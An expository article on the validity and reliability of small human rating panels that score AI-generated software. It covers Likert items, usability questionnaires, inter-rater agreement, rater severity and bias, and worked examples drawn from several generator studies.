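# Human rating of AI-generated software: how far small Likert-scale reviewer panels can be trusted on functional completeness and user experience

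## What a reviewer panel measures and what internal validity requires

AI software generators turn a written request, often only a sentence or two, into a working program, such as a bookkeeping website. To evaluate these programs, many researchers who build or compare the generators have a few people use the programs and score them, usually from 1 to 5. The group is called a panel, and each member is a rater. The raters are mostly asked about functional completeness and user experience. Functional completeness is how far the program's functions cover the tasks and goals in the request. User experience is what a person perceives and feels when using the program, including its ease of use and appearance.

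Studies usually average the scores for each tool, and readers take the higher average to mean the better tool. They are right only if the scores measure the quality named in the question and the difference between the averages comes from the tools, not from something else in the study. Researchers call the second condition internal validity.

### Why people do the scoring

Automated tests cost less than human reviewers. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with one that someone has specified in advance. *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (2024), which introduced the software generator AgileGen, took its tests for 30 small web projects from existing reference programs. For one project, a daily water intake tracker, AgileGen sometimes built a tracker that counts up to the daily amount and sometimes one that counts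 down from it. Either would work for a user, but the count-down tracker is less likely to pass the tests. The GPT-3.5 version of AgileGen passed only 12 percent of the tests on this project.

AgileGen's developers also used SRDD, a collection of 1,200 software requests. They turned to human raters because SRDD has no reference programs from which to derive tests, and because automatic measures cover function but not visual appeal.

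Requests from real users make the problem worse because they are often vague, and a vague request has many acceptable answers. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an automated benchmark for generated web applications, uses 369 requests collected from real traffic. Their median length was 105 characters, and 63 percent left part of the specification open. According to the paper, a source-code check can count a function as present even when a broken button on the first page keeps users from reaching it. An AI agent that clicks through the application avoids this mistake, but when its check fails, the function may be missing or the agent may not have found it. Liu and colleagues regard human evaluation as the direct measure and validated their benchmark against it, with 85.3 percent agreement on 197 comparisons. Even when software does the routine scoring, human judgment is still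 the standard it is checked against, so errors in that judgment also affect the automated benchmark.

A program can also pass its tests and still be unpleasant to use. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, compared 288 generated web applications and argue that visual polish, correct function and user trust often do not occur together. They also argue that testing small functions in isolation is not enough for an application whose interface, server and database have to work together. *WebTestBench* (2026) likewise holds that functional correctness alone does not capture the quality of an application. A test is still better than a panel when there is one right answer, as with a currency converter.

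### From ten prompts to two averages

A typical study, invented here as an example, compares two generators, Tool A and Tool B. The researchers write ten prompts, including one for a hair salon's booking page, and give each prompt once to each tool, producing 20 applications. Three raters use all 20 and score each one for functional completeness and user experience, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). This gives 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 scores.

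For functional completeness, the raters give Tool A's booking page 4, 4 and 3, and Tool B's 4, 3 and 2. The other nine prompts go the same way. For each tool the researchers then add up 30 scores and divide:

$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{p=1}^{10}\sum_{r=1}^{3} x_{A,p,r}$$

Here $x_{A,p,r}$ is the score that rater $r$ gave to Tool A's application for prompt $p$. Suppose the functional completeness scores sum to 117 for Tool A and 105 for Tool B, giving averages of 3.9 and 3.5. For user experience, the sums are 123 and 108, and the averages are 4.1 and 3.6. The abstract reports that Tool A outperforms Tool B on both measures. Neither the averages nor the abstract shows that a rater gave the booking page a 2, or why.

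Published studies use much the same method, including studies of written documents. *REQINONE* (Zhu, Cordeiro and Sun, 2025) reports average scores from three software engineering experts, who rated five requirements documents, four of them AI-generated, on questions answered from 1 to 5. *From Reviews to Requirements* (Sakib, Akhand and colleagues, 2026) used three practitioners to score user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of a function somebody wants. The stories came from three AI set-ups and a pair of human experts, and the average scores for these four sources ranged from 4.39 to 4.53.

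### Likert items and the spacing of the numbers

Each question in the example study is a Likert item, a statement or question that a rater answers on an ordered scale. The name comes from the psychologist Rensis Likert. In the strict sense, a Likert scale combines several items on one quality into a single score, but software papers often use the term for the answer format of a single item, as Zhu and colleagues do. The example study has only one item for each of its two qualities, so it has no Likert scale in the strict sense, and each rating depends on the wording of one question. Longer questionnaires are meant to reduce this weakness.

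The numbers on a Likert item indicate only order. A rater may give 2 to an application whose main function fails and 3 to one whose main function works, while the much smaller difference between 4 and 5 may be only a missing confirmation message. Averaging the ratings treats these two differences as equal.

This can change which application wins. If one application gets ratings of 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 2, 3 and 5, the second wins by 3.33 to 3. But if the five possible answers correspond to quality levels of 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, so that the step from 2 to 3 is the largest, the same ratings give the first application an average of 4 and the second 3.67.

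Statistical tests that use only the order of the scores avoid assuming that the steps between them are equal. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) uses such tests but warns that subjective ratings can still mask individual preferences. Ortiz and colleagues ran a rank-based test on their 1-to-5 ratings and also fitted a linear model, which assumes equal steps. A simpler safeguard is to publish how many 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s each tool received. If Tool A's share of ratings at or above each score is at least as large as Tool B's, Tool B cannot have the higher average, however the scores are spaced. Readers cannot check this from the averages alone.

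### Reliability and the four kinds of validity

A score is reliable to the extent that other raters, or the same raters on another day, would give the same one. The example study fails on reliability if three new, equally qualified raters would put Tool B ahead. Its researchers can at least compare their three raters with one another. *A-SAW* (2026) reports a single scoring pass over software design documents and notes that this makes measurement error inseparable from real differences between the documents and rules out any agreement statistic. The rater there was an AI model, but the same logic applies to people. In the AgileGen study, 20 participants each took three of the 60 projects, without overlap, so only one person scored each application. Those scores may be reliable, but the data provide no way to check.

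Validity is whether a study supports its authors' conclusions. Software engineering researchers mostly use four types of validity from *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (2012), a textbook by Claes Wohlin and colleagues, which took them from the social sciences. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) and *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) give short definitions.

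Internal validity is the extent to which a study correctly identifies cause and effect. The example study would lack it if the researchers ran Tool A's applications on a fast server and Tool B's on a slow one. Tool B's pages would then feel sluggish and get lower user experience scores because of the server rather than the tool.

Construct validity is how faithfully a measure captures the concept behind it. The study lacks it if raters judge functional completeness by counting menu entries without trying them. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, distinguish between a poorly defined concept, a set of indicators too narrow for the concept, and indicators that systematically misrepresent it. The single question on user experience is too narrow. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found generally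 weak associations among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, so a satisfied rater may not have been quick or successful.

External validity is how far the findings hold beyond the study. If all ten prompts ask for one-page sites, the result is weak evidence about a shop with accounts and payments.

Conclusion validity is the soundness of the statistical inference. The study lacks it if its researchers declare the gap of 0.4 significant by treating the 30 scores per tool as independent observations, when they come from three people and ten prompts. Low reliability also weakens conclusion validity, because noisy scores make a gap of that size more likely to arise by chance. Another common scheme has reliability itself as the fourth heading. *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018) criticizes the way authors use that scheme.

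### What internal validity asks of a panel study

Some rating studies do not need to address internal validity. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey of practitioners, omits it on the grounds that the survey explores no causal relationship. A study that reports that one tool outperforms another does need to address it, because it attributes the difference to the tool.

Internal validity requires that everything apart from the tool that could affect the scores be the same for both sets of applications, or vary in a way that favors neither. The prompts must match, and so must the hosting, which is why Ortiz and colleagues deployed all their applications in one standardized environment. The order of presentation must not favor one tool, because people respond differently as they go along. In *FeedAIde* (2026), a study of a tool for reporting problems with apps, participants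 reported the same issue twice, and the researchers varied the order in case the second report came out shorter.

Raters should also not know which tool produced the output they are rating. AgileGen's developers replaced tool names with ID numbers, and Sakib and colleagues hid the sources of their user stories. In *A-SAW*, however, one group of documents carried a line, visible to the rater, attributing them to an AI agent. In *FeedAIde*, one of the two expert raters was an author of the paper. The team used detailed guidelines and independent assessment to limit bias, which helps, but guidelines do not remove a rater's stake in the result.

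On a panel of three, one rater's bias could account for most of the published gap between the tools. Suppose one rater recognizes Tool B's house style, dislikes it, and scores each of its ten applications one point lower for functional completeness than they deserve. That removes 10 points from the sum of 30 scores and lowers Tool B's average by 0.33. Without that bias, the published gap of 0.4 would have been 0.07.

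Tighter control makes a study less realistic. Short prompts and one fixed hosting environment make the comparison cleaner, but few customers would pay for the tasks being compared. *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues, 2025) revisits a survey from ten years earlier, which found that researchers often held strong, opposing opinions on this trade-off. In a comparison of tools, there is a stronger case for putting internal validity first, because there is little point in generalizing a difference that the tools did not cause.

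### Where authors file the rater's subjectivity

Nearly every study with human raters acknowledges that ratings are subjective, but studies put this acknowledgement under different headings. Two more studies help show the range. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had reviewers rate AI-written reviews of assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, secure or reliable. Wellhausen, Reinhardt and Schneider (2026), in *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements*, had two raters judge whether each of 300 app reviews was relevant to usability.

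| Study | Raters and task | Heading for rater subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | Three practitioners scoring user stories | Internal validity |
| Yu and colleagues | Two reviewers rating AI-written reviews | Internal validity |
| Zhu and colleagues | Three experts scoring requirements documents | Construct validity |
| Wellhausen and colleagues | Two raters giving true-or-false labels | Conclusion validity |

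All but Zhu and colleagues cite the same textbook for their headings. Sakib and colleagues list differences in human judgment twice, the second time under conclusion validity. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), in which developers graded short pieces of code, lists two quite different concerns under internal validity: too few grades per piece, and graders' own preferences in coding style.

This confusion extends beyond these papers. Sjøberg and Bergersen split the discussions of construct validity in 83 journal articles on experiments with people into 310 segments. Three-fifths of the segments were about something else, most often internal validity. The two classified the segments together, using a deliberately minimal definition of construct validity, and they acknowledge that a broader one would include more segments. Even so, *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* seems right that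 the validity headings have often become a "quick fix" at the end of a paper.

Rater errors differ in how they affect the comparison between systems. If raters disagree at random, the problem is reliability, and averaging over more raters reduces it. Yu and colleagues' concern that reviewers hold different opinions is of this kind. If a rater's leaning favors one system, it threatens internal validity, and adding raters with the same leaning does not help. In the example study, a rater who is equally harsh on both tools lowers both averages but doesn't change the gap, because every rater scored both tools. Sakib and colleagues hid the sources from their raters, so personal taste probably added mostly disagreement, unless it happened to match the style of one source.

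A question that measures the wrong thing lacks construct validity, and agreement among the raters will not reveal the problem. Three raters who all count menu entries will agree perfectly, even if the question was meant to measure something else. Zhu and colleagues feared that their experts understood the criteria differently. They were right to class this as a problem of construct validity to the extent that the experts were scoring different qualities under one name.

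A failure of construct validity can also become a failure of internal validity, as Sjøberg and Bergersen point out. If completeness scores partly reflect looks and Tool A makes prettier pages, Tool A can win on completeness without being more complete. This effect is hard to separate from real differences in function. When AgileGen's developers removed the component that plans the visual design, the average human score for how well the program met its specification fell from 2.25 to 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 3. The share of automated tests passed also fell, from 62.5 to 54.0 percent, so some of the lost function was real. We can't tell from these two results how much of the drop in the human score came from plainer pages.

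## Questionnaires for functional completeness and user experience

The meaning of a panel's scores depends first on the question the raters answer. The usual definition of functional completeness comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software product quality. According to *Functional Suitability*, a web page that summarizes this part of the standard, the functions should cover "all the specified tasks and intended users' objectives". Two related but separate qualities are functional correctness, which is how accurate the results are, and functional appropriateness, which is how much the functions help people get their tasks done.

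The hair salon's booking page from the invented study of Tool A and Tool B could have three kinds of fault. If it has no way to book, it is incomplete. If it books Tuesday when the customer picks Wednesday, it is incorrect, and if it requires a postal address before showing a price, it is less appropriate. A rater who sees only the question "How complete are the functions?" will probably take off points for all three. That is sensible, but nobody can tell from the score which fault lowered it.

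The "intended users' objectives" are harder to determine when the request is short. One request in *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* was "I need a bookkeeping assistant website." It does not say whether the site must produce a yearly summary, so each rater has to decide what a bookkeeper would want. AgileGen's developers partly avoided this problem because ten of their 20 raters had each proposed a project and then rated the applications for it. Even so, one of these raters, who had asked for a page that picks a random student to answer a question, was surprised to find a list for excluding absent students, an objective the rater had not thought of beforehand.

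In a draft of the companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC (2026) list measures of functional completeness but set no values for rating levels, because these depend on the kind of product and its users' needs. Researchers who want a 1-to-5 item therefore have to describe the levels themselves or let the raters decide what each level means.

### Three ways to score completeness

The simplest method is a single item that asks for an overall impression from 1 to 5. It lets raters give more weight to the functions that matter most. But each rater decides which functions to consider and how much weight to give them, and readers can't infer those choices from the score.

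A graded scale describes each level in words. AgileGen's raters used one that runs from 0 to 3, under the name "code executability":

- 0: the code does not work, or has nothing to do with the request.
- 1: the code runs but may not meet all the workflow requirements.
- 2: the code runs and mostly matches the requirements.
- 3: the code runs flawlessly and the output is exactly as specified.

The level descriptions limit raters' discretion but still leave some room for judgment. For example, an application that lacks one feature fits both level 1 and level 2. Level 3 also requires correct output, so the scale covers correctness as well as completeness.

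The third method is to count how many items on a list of required features the software satisfies. PSM (2004), a measurement specification for software testing, describes an early form, which counts the "shall" statements in the specification and then how many of those requirements passed their tests. PSM classes the second count as objective if the test results are unequivocal and as subjective if someone has to judge what counts as a pass. With human raters, a feature count therefore replaces one large judgment with several small ones. Someone also has to write the list, and a short request leaves that person to decide many of the features.

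Suppose the list for the booking page has ten features: a price list, opening hours, stylist profiles, a photo gallery, customer reviews, a language switch, a map, a contact form, a calendar of free times, and a booking form. In one version, seven features work and the map is missing. The other two work partly, because the calendar shows only the current week and the contact form accepts invalid email addresses. A second version has the same two partial features and a working map, but the booking form is missing.

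| Method | Map missing | Booking form missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression, 1 to 5 | Probably 4 | Probably 1 or 2 |
| Graded scale, 0 to 3 | Probably 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Count, working features only | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Count, half credit for partial features | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Count with half credit, booking form worth five features | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

Both versions get the same unweighted count, although the second is useless as a booking page. A rater's overall impression would distinguish them immediately. Weighting the features helps the count, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the scores of 86 and 57 percent result from the choice of five as a weight. Researchers can at least publish their weights before rating starts, which they can't do with the weights a rater applies mentally.

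Features also depend on one another. If the list included canceling a booking, the second version would fail on two features instead of one, both because of the missing booking form.

A count of functions can also miss a problem that a rater notices immediately. AgileGen generated an application for practicing shooting accuracy in sports that let users choose a sport, enter a distance and target size, and get a report with technical feedback. It would do well on a list of those functions, but a participant said that it felt more like a web application for recording training than a game, and it scored 2. The low score reflected this problem, but 17 of AgileGen's 20 applications from the same collection of requests scored 2 and the other three scored 3, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether an application had this kind of problem or a missing feature, such as a map.

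Of the three, the feature count is the best main measure for comparing tools, because other people can check it line by line. An overall impression is also worth collecting. Where the two disagree, as they would on the page without a booking form, the feature list probably has the wrong weights or lacks something users care about.

### Scoring features one by one

In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI models build web applications from screenshots, with no description of how the applications should behave. The benchmark has 95 sets of screenshots and sorts interactions into seven categories, such as searching and filtering lists, checking forms, and keeping information when the user moves to another page. Two experts in building web interfaces listed the categories that each set implied; a search box, for example, implies that the user can search.

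For 45 of the 95 sets, two annotators then used every generated application and labeled each category. A category is "working" (1) if all its functions work, "failed" (0) if none do, and "partial" (0.5) otherwise, so a category with one working function out of five gets the same score as a category with four.

If the two annotators agree, their label stands. If they are one step apart, the category gets the midpoint, which is 0.75 for working and partial or 0.25 for partial and failed. If one chooses working and the other failed, a third annotator decides. This is a fair way to reach a total, but it turns disagreement between annotators into a quality score. Four categories at 0.75 total 3 points, the same as three undisputed successes and one undisputed failure.

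Chen and colleagues also reported agreement among the annotators as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 for whether the interaction was present in the application, 0.72 for whether it worked, and 0.84 for how much of the application it involved. Agreement was lowest on whether the interaction worked, which is the question closest to what a completeness score is meant to answer. The 95 percent interval for that question was 0.66 to 0.78, even though the annotators had written rules and only three labels to choose from. There is no obvious reason to expect higher agreement from a panel using one unexplained 1-to-5 item.

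The benchmark also weights its categories. An interaction that affects only one part of a page counts once, one that changes shared data counts twice, and one whose effect must persist when the user moves to another page counts three times. With equal weights, the leading model would have scored 40.1 instead of 36.8 out of 100, but the six models would have ranked the same. Weights mattered more in the booking example because the second version lacked the feature with the largest weight.

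Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, used a simpler label, marking each requirement as implemented or not implemented. Their benchmark, E2EDevBench, asks AI agents to write 50 software projects from requirements documents. The original projects come from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. An AI model drafted each requirements document from the original project's code and description, and people corrected it. Three graduate students in computer science judged 546 requirements in ten of the generated projects.

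Each pair of students gave the same label to between 78 and 88 percent of the requirements. These percentages are not comparable to an alpha of 0.72, because they include agreement by chance. Two people who labeled half of the requirements "implemented" at random would agree on about half of them. Zeng and colleagues also report correlations, which would be close to zero for random labels. An AI model judged the same requirements, and its judgments correlated with each of the three students' at above 0.62.

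They chose yes-or-no labels because earlier studies had found them more reliable than subjective scores. But raters must then answer yes or no for a feature that only partly works. For the booking page, one careful rater could report seven features out of ten and another nine, both with defensible reasons.

Zeng and colleagues also sorted the unmet requirements by cause. The function was missing in 32.4 percent of cases, incomplete in 18.1 percent, and fully written but behaving incorrectly in 34.1 percent. In another 15.3 percent, it failed because something it relied on was defective or missing. By the ISO/IEC definitions, about a third of these failures concern correctness. A rater who only checks whether each function exists would miss them, and a high completeness score would fit the definition but mislead anyone who wants to use the program.

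### Standard questionnaires for user experience

User experience has no natural list of features to count, so researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. ISO/IEC terms are less helpful here. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2023), replaced "usability" with "interaction capability" and "user interface aesthetics" with "user engagement", but most rating studies keep the older terms. A separate standard covers quality in use.

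The User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) has 26 items. Each item is a pair of opposites, such as complicated and easy, with seven steps between them that score from −3 to +3. The items form six scales:

- Attractiveness: whether people like the product overall.
- Perspicuity: how easy it is to understand and learn.
- Efficiency: whether people can finish tasks without needless effort.
- Dependability: whether people feel in control of it.
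- Stimulation: whether it is interesting to use.
- Novelty: whether it seems original.

AgileGen's developers chose the UEQ because their applications were static pages with no server behind them. They considered website questionnaires, but these cover qualities such as responsiveness, which hardly apply to a static page.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is shorter. It has ten statements, and people answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones negative, so the scoring reverses the latter:

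$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer to statement $i$, and the result lies between 0 and 100. Somebody who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one earns 3 points on each of the ten statements, for a score of 75. Somebody who ticks 4 all the way down without reading gets 50, because each positive statement then earns 3 points and each negative one earns only 1. The score is not a percentage, so 75 does not mean that people completed 75 percent of their tasks.

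The Computer System Usability Questionnaire (CSUQ), which James Lewis published in 1995, has 19 statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. In the standard scoring, eight statements measure how useful the system is, seven the quality of its information and three the quality of its interface. The overall score is the average of all 19.

### What several items add to one

Averaging several items reduces the influence of any one of them. If a rater misreads a seven-point question and answers one point too low, a single-item score falls by a full point, while a four-item average falls by a quarter of a point. Several items can also cover more of the concept. User experience includes both ease of use and visual appeal, and a rater can easily find software simple to use but unpleasant to look at.

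Separate scales also help explain a result. When AgileGen's developers removed the component that plans the visual design, Attractiveness fell noticeably and the other five scales fell only a little. Perspicuity fell especially far when they removed the component that writes structured requirements. A single question about user experience would have shown both declines without indicating their causes.

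Researchers often check a multi-item scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. In its standardized form, with $k$ items and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With four items and an average correlation of 0.5 between them, Cronbach's alpha is 2/2.5, or 0.80. With eight such items, it is 0.89. Cronbach's alpha measures agreement among items, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, which usually measures agreement among raters.

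A scale can do extremely well on the former while the raters disagree completely. In this invented example, two raters answer four seven-point items about two applications:

| Rater and application | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, application X | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Rater 1, application Y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Rater 2, application X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
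| Rater 2, application Y | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |

Within each row the four answers are nearly the same, and Cronbach's alpha, in its usual form based on variances, is 0.98. But Rater 1 strongly prefers X, Rater 2 strongly prefers Y, and both applications average 4.5. The high alpha means that the items measure each rater's opinion very consistently, so a study that reports only alpha has not shown that its raters agree. Even with 20 more items, we couldn't tell from these two raters whether a third would prefer X or Y.

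High consistency among items can even be a bad sign. If raters score every item higher because they like the colors, the items will correlate strongly. Psychologists call this spread of one impression into other scores the halo effect.

Standard questionnaires also do not fully separate user experience from completeness. The CSUQ version in the REprompt study, which the next part describes, includes the statement "The functions provided by the system meet my needs," so a missing function directly lowers the usability score. AgileGen inserts gray placeholder images when it has no real ones, and its developers think these can lower an application's visual scores even when its functions are complete.

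### The AgileGen panel

AgileGen dates from 2024 and ran on models that are long out of date, so its scores are useful only as an example of how a panel works. The 20 raters each received 20 dollars. Eleven were students and nine worked in fields such as finance, education and design. Eight had only basic computer skills, and two had more than three years of programming experience. All attended an online training session where the developers demonstrated the scoring on two applications from outside the study.

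Including raters with few technical skills makes sense for a tool aimed at people who can't program. The training was useful too, because it gave all the raters the same examples before they started rating.

On the 0-to-3 scale, AgileGen's applications scored 3 in half of the 40 projects and 2 in another 45 percent. The newer of two versions of ChatDev, a competing tool, scored 3 in only 2.5 percent and 2 in 65 percent. On the UEQ, AgileGen averaged 1.26, with every scale except Novelty above +1. The developers call this above average. It is above the midpoint of zero, but not necessarily above the average for other software, since people may well give positive scores to most products that work at all.

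The study had only one rater per project, so it cannot show how much raters agree. But that rater saw every tool's application for the project, so comparisons between tools are more reliable than the individual scores.

The questionnaire was also a lot of work. Raters filled in a separate UEQ form for each application, and the main comparison covered nine tool versions. A rater assigned three of the 40 projects would have filled in 27 forms, or 702 items, before rating the versions with components removed. People who answer that many items may start to repeat the same answers, which would make their opinions look more consistent than they are.

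### The REprompt panel

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *REPROMPT*, tested a system that expands a user's short request into detailed instructions before an AI tool builds the software. They used 20 requests, ten for games and ten for tools, all as brief as "I want a snake game". They compared the system with three baselines: the unchanged request, a version a model had expanded by reasoning step by step, and a requirements document from the agent system MetaGPT. The online platform YouWare built an application from each set of instructions.

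Eight volunteers from East China Normal University did the rating. They read a description of an application's main functions, explored it in a session of up to an hour, and filled in a 19-item version of the CSUQ. Average overall satisfaction, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Instructions | Ten games | Ten tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 3.10 | 6.20 |
| Step-by-step expansion | 5.40 | 6.10 |
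| MetaGPT | 4.40 | 6.10 |
| REprompt | 6.30 | 6.50 |

Shi and colleagues publish the score of every application, so readers can see which ones account for the differences in the averages. For the tools, REprompt's lead of 0.3 over the unchanged request comes from two applications. The personal website rose from 5 to 7 and the clock-in application from 5 to 6, while the other eight scores are identical. A change in one rater's mood could have erased that lead. The result for games is much stronger. REprompt scored higher on nine of the ten games and tied on the other, and four games rose by five or six points. Ordinary disagreement between raters is unlikely to produce that pattern.

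The results of a smaller experiment in the same paper are more fragile. The researchers used MetaGPT to prepare the documents for four applications and improved the instructions of one of its agents at a time. With better instructions for the "team leader" agent, average satisfaction rose from 4.5 to 5.75. That is a total gain of five points across the four applications, but four of those points came from a sliding-block puzzle, which rose from 2 to 6, and the calculator's score fell.

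The separate scores are sometimes informative. The minesweeper game from the unchanged request got 7 for interface quality but 1 for overall satisfaction, so at least in this case, a highly rated interface was not enough for a good overall score.

However, the overall score seems to come from a single question, probably the last item on the form, which asks about overall satisfaction. All 96 published values for overall satisfaction are whole numbers, which an average of 19 answers would almost never produce. The main result therefore has the same weakness as a single Likert item, even though the volunteers answered 18 other questions.

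The whole-number scores are also hard to reconcile with the method Shi and colleagues describe, in which two evaluators assessed each application and the final score is their average. Averages of two whole numbers should often end in .5, but none of the 96 do. The information and interface scores move only in thirds, as they would if three questions were each answered once. The two evaluators may have agreed on joint answers, or the tables may hold only one person's scores. Whatever the reason, readers can't use these scores to see how two independent raters differed.

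The paper reports no agreement statistic and no measure of spread around the averages. It does not state which volunteer rated which application, or whether the volunteers knew which method had produced it. Whether they knew matters most for the games, where the differences are too large to be random disagreement but could have come from raters who knew which result the researchers hoped to see. The workload is also unclear. Two one-hour sessions for each of the 96 applications would have taken every volunteer 24 hours.

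The questionnaire's wording also differs from the original. Lewis's statements are all positive, whereas this version includes negative ones. The paper marks two of them as reverse-scored but not a third, that the system has too many unnecessary functions. If the researchers did not reverse that item, agreeing with the complaint raised the score. The answer labels run from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", an odd fit for a statement like "The system is easy to use." Evidence that the original CSUQ works well doesn't automatically apply to a version with different statements and labels.

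Shi and colleagues list the subjectivity of manual scoring under external validity, a heading none of the earlier examples used. They used two evaluators to address this subjectivity.

### What a short session cannot reveal

Functional suitability and interaction capability are two of the nine characteristics in the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. The others include security, reliability and maintainability. A person who tries an application for an hour learns little about these, and even some functional failures are hard to see on the screen.

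AgileGen's news application, for example, was supposed to judge the credibility of news articles and explain its scores with evidence. The generated application let users upload an article, click a button and view an evaluation, but it only simulated the analysis. AgileGen's developers acknowledge this in the paper and call it reasonable for a prototype. The application still scored at least 2 out of 3, since none of the 20 applications in its group scored lower. A rater could have exposed the simulation by uploading an obviously false article, but people testing whether a page works often just check that a result appears.

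Wrong results are also easy to miss when the tester tries only what the program's author had in mind. In E2EDevBench, the tests that agents wrote for their own programs passed 93 percent of the time, while the original projects' tests, which a separate AI agent adapted to the new programs, passed only 60 percent of the time. Some of the extra failures may come from the adaptation, but Zeng and colleagues take the gap as a sign of hidden defects. Like an agent testing its own program, a rater who follows the buttons on the screen mostly tries cases that the program already handles.

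Data loss usually becomes visible only after the user does something and then leaves the page. Chen and colleagues compared two online shops that different models had built from the same screenshots. In both, they clicked "Add to Cart" twice and opened the cart page. One shop updated its counter and kept the items. The other looked closer to the original screenshots but did not update the cart. A common cause is that the program stores the items in a part of the page that the browser discards when the user leaves. On interactions of this kind, five of the six models scored at most 3.5 out of 100, and the best scored 15.8. Raters will find such failures if they are told to change pages and come back, but only some will if they are just invited to explore.

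Security flaws are even harder to detect, because an insecure function can look the same as a secure one. Chen and colleagues did not test security, but their method offers a hint of the problem. To take pictures of pages behind a login, their software searches a generated application's code for where it stores login records and adds a fake one. If it can't find that place, it can fill in the login form with invented details. A login that accepts either the fake record or the invented details protects nothing. The applications were test prototypes, so no real accounts were at risk, and the paper does not report how often these methods worked. But a rater with a test account would see a login page that lets the right person in, and would reasonably mark the function as working. To find the flaw, someone would have to try getting in without a valid account or read the code.

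Raters who never open the code cannot judge its maintainability, which is how easily developers can understand and change it later. Among the unmet requirements in E2EDevBench, 10.4 percent broke the required software structure or the agreed way for other programs to call the code. Another 6.4 percent were unmet because the agent had named a function but left it empty. Some of these empty functions show up as dead buttons, but a broken internal structure may not show up until a developer tries to add a feature months later.

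## How individual raters bias the scores

Two people can use the same application, answer the same question about it and give it different scores. Some of these differences don't matter when researchers compare tools, while others can decide which tool wins. A simple model helps to tell them apart. It treats the score that rater $r$ gives to an application from tool $t$ as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{t,r} = q_t - s_r + b_{t,r} + e_{t,r}$$

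- $q_t$ is the application's quality, meaning the average score it would get from all suitable raters if none of them favored a tool.
- $s_r$ is the rater's severity, the number of points by which this rater scores everything lower than other raters do. It is negative for a lenient rater.
- $b_{t,r}$ is the rater's leaning, the number of points this rater adds or takes away because of the tool and not because of the quality in question.
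- $e_{t,r}$ is noise, which covers everything that would change if the same rater scored the application again on another day.

Suppose Tool A's booking page has a quality of 4. One rater is a point harsher than average, likes Tool A's visual style enough to add half a point, and is tired enough that day to take off half a point. The score is 4 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. The researchers see only the 3 and can't tell what lowered it.

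### Severity in crossed and nested designs

In this invented example, three raters score three applications:

| | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three raters rank the applications in the same order and space them one point apart. They differ only in severity. Rater 1 scores each application one point higher than Rater 2 does, and Rater 3 scores each one point lower than Rater 2.

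Severity distorts a comparison when different raters score different tools (a nested design). Suppose Tool A and Tool B each produce an application with a quality of 4. If only Rater 1, who scores a point too high, rates Tool A's application, and only Rater 3, who scores a point too low, rates Tool B's, then Tool A gets a 5 and Tool B gets a 3, even though the applications are equally good.

In a crossed design, every rater scores every tool. Both tools then get a 5, a 4 and a 3, and both average 4. Subtracting one rater's score for Tool B from the same rater's score for Tool A shows why:

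$$x_{A,r} - x_{B,r} = (q_A - q_B) + (b_{A,r} - b_{B,r}) + (e_{A,r} - e_{B,r})$$

A rater's severity $s_r$ affects both tools' scores equally, so it cancels when the scores are compared, but a leaning toward one tool does not. If Rater 2 adds a point to Tool A's application out of sympathy, Tool A's average rises to 4.33 and Tool A wins. Averaging across a panel can offset leanings in opposite directions, but not leanings that the raters share.

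Differences in rater severity can bias a comparison between tools when scores are missing. If Rater 3, the most severe, doesn't score Tool B's application, Tool B averages 4.5, from a 5 and a 4, and beats Tool A's average of 4 without being any better. Researchers can avoid this by using only scores from raters who scored both tools, or by adjusting statistically for severity.

Readers who compare an average of 3.9 in one paper with an average of 3.5 in another are comparing scores from different panels, and the second panel may simply have been harsher.

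Full crossing, where every rater scores every application, takes a lot of the raters' time. In the AgileGen study, this would have meant 360 applications per rater (nine tool versions for each of 40 projects). Instead, each rater scored every tool's application for a few projects, which is enough for a rater's severity to cancel out when the tools are compared. In the REprompt study, severity cancels out only if the same two volunteers evaluated all four versions of a request, which the paper does not state.

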